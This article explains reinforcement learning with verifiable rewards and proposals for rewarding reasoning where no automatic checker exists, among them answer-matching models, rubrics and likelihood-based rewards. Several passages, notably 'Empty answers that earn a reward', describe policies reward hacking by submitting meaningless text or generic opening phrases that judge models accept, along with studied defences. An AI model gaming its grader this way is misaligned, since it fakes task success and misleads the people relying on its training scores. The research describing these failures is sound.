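# Reinforcement learning for reasoning beyond automatically checkable tasks

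## What reinforcement learning needs from a checker

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Since 2024, developers of large language models have used it to build "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before giving a final answer. Many of these models gained their skill in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the reward comes from a checker, an automatic procedure that reliably decides whether an answer is correct. A checker may compare the answer with an answer key or run the model's program against a set of tests.

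Much of the work people give language models has no such checker. No program can certify that a reply to a worried patient, a legal brief, or a short story is good. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the training method and replace the checker. They disagree about what the replacement should be, and some doubt that any will work.

### How the training works

The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Its developers used the usual procedure for training on human preferences but replaced the learned reward model with a simple function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct response and zero otherwise. They trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, a mix of math problems and instructions whose constraints a program can test. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model,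 described in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek used its own algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

A training step begins with a question. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes several responses to it; DeepSeek sampled 16. The checker extracts the final answer from each response and gives a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It ignores the reasoning that led there. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far a response lies above or below the rest of its group:

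Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The algorithm then updates the policy's parameters to make the two correct responses more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. It caps the size of each update and penalizes the policy for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. If only one of the four responses were correct, the mean would drop to 0.25 and that response would have an advantage of about +1.7, against −0.6 for each failure, so a correct response has more influence on the update when correct responses are rare.

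If all four responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens on questions that are too hard for the policy and on those it always gets right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes, and that some later algorithms discard them. Older algorithms trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage therefore depends entirely on how a response compares with the others to the same prompt. A grader that cannot tell those responses apart is of no use here, even if its judgments are sound in general.

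DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions by people, and its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi described RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models. But DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which was trained narrowly on reasoning tasks, remained limited in writing and in answering open-domain questions.

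The advantage formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, so it is easy to replace the checker with another grader. This also makes the replacement dangerous because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### What a good checker supplies

The best-known account of why checkers matter is AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei points out that some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to verify than to solve. Other tasks are harder to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Preparation can make verification easier. Once somebody has written an answer key for a mathematics competition or good test cases for a programming problem, checking any number of attempts is trivial.

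Wei derives from this what he calls verifier's law, which states that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties. There should be an objective truth, so that everyone agrees which solutions are good. Checking a solution should take seconds, and it should be possible to check many at once. The verdict should have low noise, meaning that it closely tracks the solution's real quality. The reward should be continuous, so that many solutions to the same problem can be ranked by quality. Most benchmarks lack this last property because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many examples gives a graded measure.

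DeepSeek's training run illustrates why a checker needs to be fast and work at scale. With 32 questions per step, 16 responses per question and 10,400 steps, the checker graded about 5.3 million responses, more than any panel of doctors or lawyers could.

Checker errors matter even in mathematics. A checker that uses hand-written rules can fail to recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give this example in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where they tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and that share fell as the models producing the answers grew stronger.

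Gupta and Joshi give a formula for what such errors cost. If the errors strike at random, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

where the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts and the false-negative rate is the share of correct ones that it rejects. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, which leaves about 90% of the signal. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, which leaves about half. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns the wrong lesson. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds a further factor.) The formula no longer applies when the policy can learn to trigger the errors, which is a worse problem than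 random noise.

A check can also be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of a program that scores answers to search questions by comparing their words with a reference answer. The score is easy to compute and reproducible, but it rewards sloppy extraction of the answer.

Wei's main evidence for verifier's law is that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks in the field, nearly all of which are easy to check. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed, so it is a weak test of the law's claim that such tasks are harder to train AI to solve. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy reached much the same position by asking what a model can "practice".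 The task must allow many fresh attempts, and some automated process must reward each one. He thinks this explains why language models have progressed rapidly in mathematics and code but more slowly in creative and strategic work.

### Four tasks that defeat a checker

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemistry question about a solution of ethanol and 1-propanol. The answer key lists the two partial pressures as "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The model answered in a sentence, giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol, and the rule-based checker marked it wrong. The checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model had judged correct. Huang and colleagues report 47% for the same software on the same collection of questions, so the rate evidently varies with the sample of answers, but in both cases the checker rejected more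 than half of the correct answers.

Medicine poses a different difficulty, because a clinical reply must meet several requirements at once. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, grades replies against criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The examples in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) are factual accuracy, whether the reply sends the user to more urgent care when it should, and whether it follows the user's instructions. A reply can do well on accuracy and fail badly on referral to urgent care. It is also not obvious how to combine the criteria into a score. HealthBench lets strength on some criteria compensate for weakness on others, whereas *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them.

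In law, a program can often check only the less important part of a model's output. When a model predicts a court's decision, a program can check the final order but not the argument leading to it. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared two ways of training the same small model, one that rewarded only the correct order and one that rewarded the quality of the reasoning. The model trained on reasoning quality wrote better arguments and predicted the orders more accurately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) argues that great briefs differ from bad ones in argumentation, doctrinal consistency and correct citation, and that surface checks capture none of these. A program can look up whether a cited case exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether the case supports the point.

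A short story has no answer key. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that human raters of creative writing often disagree with one another, so the task lacks the first of Wei's properties, however fast or cheap the rating is. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) formally describes the true objective as a hidden quality function for which no verifier exists.

### Hard to match, or open-ended?

The literature tends to call all of these tasks "non-verifiable", although they differ in whether they have a right answer. The chemistry question has one, and any chemist would recognise it in the model's sentence, but it is hard to match one wording to another. The short story has no right answer. Two good stories on the same prompt may share nothing, and each may be good in some respects and weak in others. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) similarly describes open-ended outputs as having many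 valid forms and often meeting a request only in part. The medical and legal tasks fall in between, because a checker can match the facts in an answer but not the judgements.

Better matching can fix the first kind of problem but does little for the second. Some developers already treat the two separately. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses exact matching for fixed answers and test cases for code. It uses trained models to judge whether two free-form answers in mathematics, logic or science mean the same thing, and a preference model for search tasks.

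The distinction also affects how to read claims of breadth. General-Reasoner covers subjects from physics to finance, but Ma and colleagues built its 230,000 training questions by keeping only those with short, clearly verifiable answers. Success on these questions is evidence about a wider range of subjects, but not about essays.

### The earlier answer: human preferences

Language-model developers faced the problem of unverifiable quality before RLVR existed, and their answer was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People who cannot define a good reply can often say which of two replies they prefer. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a preference reward model, which reads a response and outputs one score. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

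P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the scores of its responses. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for creative writing, describes RLHF as the dominant way of fitting models to human taste where there is no ground truth.

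The weakness of a learned reward model is that it extrapolates its scores from a finite set of comparisons. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that as the policy trains, its responses move further from those the reward model learned on. They consider RLHF effective for helpfulness and harmlessness but ill-suited to the stricter demands of reasoning. DeepSeek's practice fits that view. It chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. For the general tasks in R1's training it did use one, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek's V3 model judged in place of human raters. It applied preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without any gain in what it was meant to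 measure.

A developer can also skip the scoring model and ask a language model, known as a judge, to grade the responses directly. The judge may work from an instruction alone, a reference answer or a list of criteria.

### What might replace the checker

The most conservative proposal keeps the reference answer and changes only how the response is compared with it, using an answer-matching model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. A second group of researchers drops the comparison and rewards the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its own chain of thought.

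When no single reference answer is enough, the leading candidate is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Other researchers focus on improving the judge, for instance by training generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. Several teams combine these signals with one another or with ordinary checkers, reasoning that one reward can compensate for another's faults.

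The remaining two views involve no substitute for a checker. One is to keep training where checkers exist and hope that the skill carries over to other work, "fingers crossed", as Karpathy puts it. The other is that reinforcement learning cannot handle open-ended tasks at all. That would be a serious limit, because according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, programs cannot verify correctness in the vast majority of real-world tasks.

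## The case for comparing answers with a reference

Exams, textbooks and educational websites contain millions of expert questions with answers. If most questions worth training on have a recorded answer, the reward can still depend on matching that answer, as it does in mathematics, and only the method of matching needs to change. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) make this case for medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They argue that grading a response without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in it, whereas comparing it with an expert's answer is usually easier.

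Su and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, reached much the same verdicts once they had the expert's answer. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, exceeded 0.86 on school mathematics and 0.88 on college exam questions. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Two models can agree because they share a mistake, but Huang and colleagues also checked GPT-4o against human annotators on 1,000 answers in mathematics and general science and found a kappa of 0.93.

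### Why rules reject correct answers

Rule-based software parses two expressions and tests whether they are equal. This works well when the answer is a single number. In Su and colleagues' exam data, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had single-number answers.

In other cases, the software rejects a correct answer because it is written differently from the recorded one. In one of Ma and colleagues' physics questions, the recorded answer is 4.9 J. The model answered 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of energy, and the software marked it wrong. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, give the example of −4in, which the software failed to match with −4ni because two symbols were swapped and the i was typeset differently.

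Checkers reject many correct answers, and how many depends on the software. Huang and colleagues tried two checkers besides the one that accepted 47% of the correct answers to Ma and colleagues' questions, and these accepted 35% and 58%. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The software's settings also matter. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

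Rules also make the opposite error, accepting answers that don't match the reference, when the answers are complicated, such as matrices or piecewise functions. Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which Math-Verify, a standard rule-based package, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, and asked people to decide which was right. In the 168 cases where both annotators gave the same verdict, o3 was right 94% of the time. In at least 83 of its mistakes, Math-Verify had accepted an answer that did not match the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled equal numbers of each kind of dispute, so the figures don't show how common either error is.

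### From a question bank to a reward

The pipeline begins with question-answer pairs. Su and colleagues used 773,000 Chinese school mathematics questions and 638,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, with basic medicine and law among the most common. The exam questions were multiple-choice, so they removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference answer. Removing the options makes a question harder. When Aggarwal and colleagues did this to a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 55.6%. In one case they traced, the Qwen model had been working backwards from the options.

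Developers then discard the unusable questions. Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million web entries, went back to the original pages, and dropped questions without a human-written answer. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out about 1 million with short, verifiable answers. They then removed the easier mathematics problems and had a newer Gemini model attempt each remaining question eight times. They discarded questions the model got wrong every time, as probably garbled, and those it got right every time, as too easy. This left 230,000 questions for training.

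Answer keys can also be wrong. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, the developers kept a question only if a strong open model could reproduce the answer in the key. About 80% of the questions passed on the first attempt, and another 4% passed after four more attempts. This filter cannot distinguish a wrong key from a question that is too hard for the filtering model, so it probably removes some of the most valuable questions along with the faulty ones.

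Developers differ in how they extract the final answer during training. Ma and colleagues require a recognisable form, such as a box around the result, and give a reward of −0.5 when extraction fails. Su and colleagues impose no format and take the last line of the response as the answer.

The answer-matching model receives the question, the reference answer and the answer extracted from the response. Ma and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, General-Verifier, on verdicts from Gemini 2.0 Flash, because using Gemini itself to check every response would have cost too much. General-Verifier writes a chain of thought before its verdict. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that gives its verdict without a chain of thought. They ran reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and trained the smaller model on 160,000 of the recorded verdicts. Its training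 data therefore included the uneven, sometimes badly formatted responses that a policy produces as it improves.

The last step turns the verdict into a reward, which can be binary, as in mathematics, or graded. In Su and colleagues' graded version, the reward depends on the probability the matching model gives to its verdict:

reward = P(match) if the verdict is "match", or 1 − P(no match) if the verdict is "no match"

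A response accepted with 90% confidence earns 0.9, and one rejected with 70% confidence earns 0.3. The score measures the model's confidence in a match, not the answer's quality. Ma and colleagues keep the binary verdict but subtract 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between an accepted answer and the reference, up to 0.5.

### What the training achieved

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each of their two collections. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly with RLOO, one of the three training algorithms they tried. Like GRPO, RLOO compares several responses to the same prompt.

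| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Rule-based reward, binary | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge, binary | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| 7B matching model, binary | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| 7B matching model, graded | 62.9 | 30.0 |

The 7B matching model did about as well as the 72B judge used to train it, and both outperformed the rule-based reward. Graded rewards made no difference in mathematics but helped with two of the three algorithms on the multi-subject questions. More data widened the gap between models and rules. When Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, multi-subject accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the matching model and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule-based reward.

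The set-up favours the matching model in two ways. First, Qwen2.5-72B graded the test answers and also supplied the training rewards, either directly or through the 7B model, so a policy that had learned where this judge is lenient would score well on the test. Second, the rule-based reward was crude. It looked for the reference answer inside the response, although the references in the mathematics test sets averaged 34 to 54 words.

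Ma and colleagues used public benchmarks, which avoids the first problem. Starting from the same base model, their General-Reasoner rose from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, and from 26.7% to 34.2% on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. In their comparison, *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025), which also trained across many subjects from that base model, reached 57.8% and 29.1%. Some of General-Reasoner's gain came from the breadth of its questions, since training on only the mathematics questions gave scores of 56.9% and 29.8%.

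The matching model improved the trained model less than its accuracy would suggest. General-Verifier accepted 78.7% of the answers that Gemini had judged correct, against 22.2% for the rules. But when Ma and colleagues trained a 4B model twice, changing only the checker, the run with the matching model scored only 2 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.4 points higher on both SuperGPQA and mathematics. Gupta and Joshi's formula helps explain the small difference. A checker that accepts 22% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones has a J of about 0.22, so the policy still learns in the right direction. Multiple-choice benchmarks such as these may also miss improvements in free-form answers. However, the rules did more than slow learning, since the run that used them levelled off after about 60 steps, while the other was still improving at step 120.

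Other groups found larger benefits. Huang and colleagues trained a 7B model on the same questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 41.4% with rules alone and 45.0% when General-Verifier rechecked answers the rules had rejected. Aggarwal and colleagues, whose training questions all have complicated mathematical answers, found that a strong matching model was crucial. They used one to improve four models by 7 to 18 points on their own benchmark.

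### Empty answers that earn a reward

A policy can fool a matching model in ways that do not work on a rule. Huang and colleagues saw this happen in mathematics. They first used an off-the-shelf 1.5B model to recheck answers the rules had rejected. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. They then fine-tuned the same model for matching. On the difficult cases, it now accepted 62% of correct answers instead of 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct.

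The improved matching model did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell, because the policy had learned to submit meaningless text that the matching model accepted. The best version of the policy reached 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone, and the run eventually collapsed.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a judge model can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it has the reference answer for comparison. They discovered this when one of their own training runs collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was accepting generic opening phrases. They then tested ten such empty responses on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time,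 Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Models built for judging did better on average. General-Verifier accepted 9.7%, though its worst case was 87%, and Su and colleagues' model accepted 1.1%.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 training examples to Su and colleagues' 160,000. In each new example, the response was only the first sentence of a solution and was labelled as wrong. The resulting 7B and 32B models, called Master-RMs, accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the empty responses, respectively. The 7B model did not become too strict, since its kappa with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Su and colleagues' original model.

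Huang and colleagues recommend a different defence, using matching models that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. They trained a policy against one of these, xVerify, and xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They argue that written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate. The low error rate of Su and colleagues' model fits this account, but leaving out the reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave its verdicts directly in Zhao and colleagues' main test and accepted two-thirds of the empty responses.

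The prompt seems to matter at least as much. Huang and colleagues tried similar tricks on Qwen2.5-72B, and the tricks succeeded only 1.2% of the time on average. Their prompt for off-the-shelf models left out the question and told the models to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues found that just omitting the question cut the same model's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a broader set of open-domain questions.

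All these rates come from fixed sets of answers, and a weakness found there does not always lead to failure in training. General-Verifier accepted many empty responses, yet Huang and colleagues trained against it without detecting any exploitation.

### How accurate matching models are now

Later matching models are more accurate. *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduced a family of them, designed to be robust, for both grading benchmarks and supplying rewards. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compares it with newer systems on four tests of answer matching. Math-Verify averaged 65.8%, the 32B CompassVerifier 89.4%, and GPT-5.4-Mini, a general-purpose model with an ordinary grading prompt, 91.0%. AutoVerifier reached 93.05%. CoSineVerifier, a 4B model that can run calculations, scored 92.7% on the three tests for which it has results.

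AutoVerifier improves on GPT-5.4-Mini without retraining it. The method collects the verifier's errors on 5,000 examples, groups those that recur, and turns each group into either a piece of code or an addition to the prompt. It uses a piece of code only if the code causes no new errors on those examples. The code then checks the new answers it covers and the model checks the rest, which reduces calls to the model by about a third.

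Some of the remaining 7% of errors come from questions where equivalence is a matter of judgement. Whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π depends on whether the question calls for an exact expression or a rounded number. A matching model therefore has to see the question, which rules out withholding it, one of the simplest defences against empty answers. A highly accurate model also isn't necessarily robust, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model showed.

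### The need for a short answer

Even a perfect matching model can reward only answers that agree with the reference answer, and this affects which questions are chosen. Aggarwal and colleagues left proofs, prose answers and multi-part questions out of their benchmark. They excluded multi-part questions partly because they would have had to decide how much credit to give a partial answer.

Much expert work consists of such answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a response may satisfy some requirements and not others, so a verdict of correct or incorrect is too coarse. Su and colleagues' graded reward does not solve this problem, because a score of 0.5 indicates uncertainty in the matching model, not that the answer is half right.

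Comparing answers with a reference can penalize a good answer that differs from it. Suppose a patient's case allows two sound treatments and the answer key lists only one. A response that recommends the other gets zero reward, and if some responses in its group match the key, training makes the policy less likely to recommend the unlisted treatment again. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) objects that rigid matching discourages the policy from exploring different correct answers. It proposes a reward that uses the policy's own probabilities instead of a matching model.

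## The case for scoring by the likelihood of a reference answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so training can use the policy's own probabilities to measure how well its reasoning leads to a known answer. The policy writes a chain of thought, the training program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and one pass through the model gives the probability of that reference. The reward rises with this probability. On this view, training needs no verifier, so nobody has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and the policy has no judge to fool with empty answers.

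The idea is slightly older than DeepSeek's R1. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) treats the chain of thought as a hidden variable between question and answer, and uses the logarithm of the answer's probability as a reward that the model computes for itself. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining maximizes the same quantity. In principle, any text with a continuation could therefore serve as training data, and the reference can even be a book's next chapter.

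### From probabilities to a reward

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose VeriFree, which rewards a chain of thought with the probability that the policy will write the reference answer after it. Suppose only one string counts as correct, and the policy writes it 60% of the time after a certain chain of thought. A checker would give that chain a reward of 1 in 60% of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.6 every time. The expected reward is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer is sampled, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient estimates vary no more than the checker's. The equivalence fails when several wordings are acceptable, because VeriFree counts only one of them.

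VeriFree also learns little from long reference answers. Its reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 200-token answer about 7 in 10 billion. VeriFree computes advantages with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses but does not divide by the spread of the rewards. The advantages are therefore as tiny as the probabilities when the answer is long.

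*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. In its example, two three-token answers have probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products differ fivefold because of one unlikely token, which may be just an unexpected synonym, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55.

Taking logarithms also avoids the problem, because it turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the 200-token answer is about −21, which a computer can handle easily. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.105 for both the short and the long answer. Every response in a group is scored against the same reference, so this division does not change their ranking. It does change how much each question counts relative to the others, except under GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores cancels the effect.

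*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refines the log-probability with a method called JEPO. Suppose two chains give the reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The policy's overall chance of producing the reference is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average, so the plain log-probability understates the policy's chance of producing the reference. JEPO instead takes the log of the group's mean probability, which gets closer to the true value as the group grows. To credit a single chain, it subtracts the same quantity computed without that chain, which gives the good chain +1.61 and the bad one −0.59 in this example.

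The table compares the rewards when every token of the reference has a probability of 0.9 and all chains in the group do equally well. In the formulas, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the reference's n tokens.

| Reward | Formula | 3 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.73 | 0.0000000007 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.9 | 0.9 |
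| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −0.32 | −21.07 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| JEPO | log of the group's mean of p₁ × … × pₙ | −0.32 | −21.07 |

### Why the gradient has two parts

With a checker, the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters. With a likelihood reward it does, because the policy supplies the probabilities, and this adds a second part to the update. Write z for a chain of thought and a\* for the reference answer, leaving the question implicit. The log-probability objective is the average reward over all chains the policy might write:

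J = Σ P(z) · log P(a\* | z)

A change in the parameters affects both factors, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ ∇P(z) · log P(a\* | z) + Σ P(z) · ∇log P(a\* | z)

Since ∇P(z) equals P(z) · ∇log P(z), both sums are averages over sampled chains, and the program can estimate them from a group of responses:

∇J = average of [ log P(a\* | z) · ∇log P(z) + ∇log P(a\* | z) ]

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reasoning. It multiplies each chain's reward by the direction that makes the chain more probable. The second term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the chain as part of the prompt. Tang and colleagues note that only supervised fine-tuning remains if the chain is empty.

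Zhou and colleagues object that the second term, which fine-tunes the policy on the reference answer, has the same weight however bad the reasoning chain is. In their example, a chain concludes that 7 apples are left when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability objective still trains the policy to write "6" after that chain, and so to disregard its own reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the fine-tuning term by the probability of the reference answer, so a chain that points to the wrong answer contributes little. But a long answer contributes little even after a good chain, because its probability is always close to zero.

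### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues avoided the length problem by training Alibaba's Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from Ma and colleagues' collection, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. For comparison, they repeated the training with rewards from General-Verifier, Ma and colleagues' answer-matching model. With VeriFree, the 8B model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.0% to 38.0% on SuperGPQA. With General-Verifier, it reached 65.9% and 37.1%. At 1.7B, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other. Zhou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between the average probability of the reference and MMLU-Pro accuracy during training. This is weak evidence that the probability measures reasoning ability, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

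Yu and colleagues added two corrections to the mean token probability. Some references are easy to guess from the question alone, so they subtract the score that the reference gets without any reasoning and set negative results to zero. They also drop questions on which the rewards in a group barely differ, using a threshold that changes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from the same collection. The trained model averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, against 52.6% with rule-based rewards, 52.0% for General-Reasoner and 49.4% for their own rerun of VeriFree. Each correction added between 1 and 3 points on the two benchmarks used to test it. Using the mean had a much larger effect. When they replaced it with the likelihood of the whole sequence, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, and from 56.5% to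 34.2% on Minerva, a mathematics test.

Yu and colleagues also tested the reward directly. Human annotators graded responses to 50 general-domain questions, and the researchers calculated how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one. Rules scored 0.61 and General-Verifier 0.69, where chance is 0.5. The mean token probability scored higher than both, even when a model of only 0.5 billion parameters computed it.

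VeriFree does worse in later comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* reports that an 8B model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks when trained with VeriFree and 51.8% when trained with General-Verifier. The training questions were selected by subject and difficulty but apparently not by answer length, which may explain the reversal. Dropping the matching model also didn't save time in these experiments, as training the 4B model took 58.7 hours with VeriFree and 57.5 with General-Verifier.

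### What happens on long answers

The benchmarks in these studies have short answers, but the approach is most promising for tasks where the answer is a page of text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested both kinds of task with two 3B models, one from Meta's Llama 3.2 series and one from Qwen2.5. They trained the models on two collections of mathematics problems with short answers (MATH and DeepScaleR) and two collections with long answers (Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies, and the proofs in NuminaMath).

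On short answers, every likelihood reward did about as well as an exact-match check when the model always chose its most probable next token. The Qwen model scored 56.8% on MATH with log-probability, 56.5% with probability, 57.4% with mean token probability and 55.9% with the exact-match check. Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning reached only 18.3%, so the chain of thought clearly helped. The rewards differed more when the model sampled its answers from its probability distribution. Accuracy then fell to 44.2% with log-probability, but only to 53.3% with probability and 55.4% with the exact-match check.

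Log-probability did better on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the reference answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so a perfect prediction scores 1. The Qwen model's perplexity on MATH was 1.55 with log-probability, 1.97 with mean token probability, 5.85 with probability and 8.25 with the check. A logarithm penalizes near-zero probabilities severely, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Spreading probability this way probably also explains why its accuracy drops under random sampling.

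The next table gives long-answer results for the Llama model on proofs and the Qwen model on Alpaca. Chain lengths are in tokens and include formatting, which accounts for the 5 tokens under supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: chain length | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 3.66 | 17 |
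| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.46 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.44 | 17 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 3.06 | 9 | 2.44 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.45 | 17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no chain | 3.04 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |

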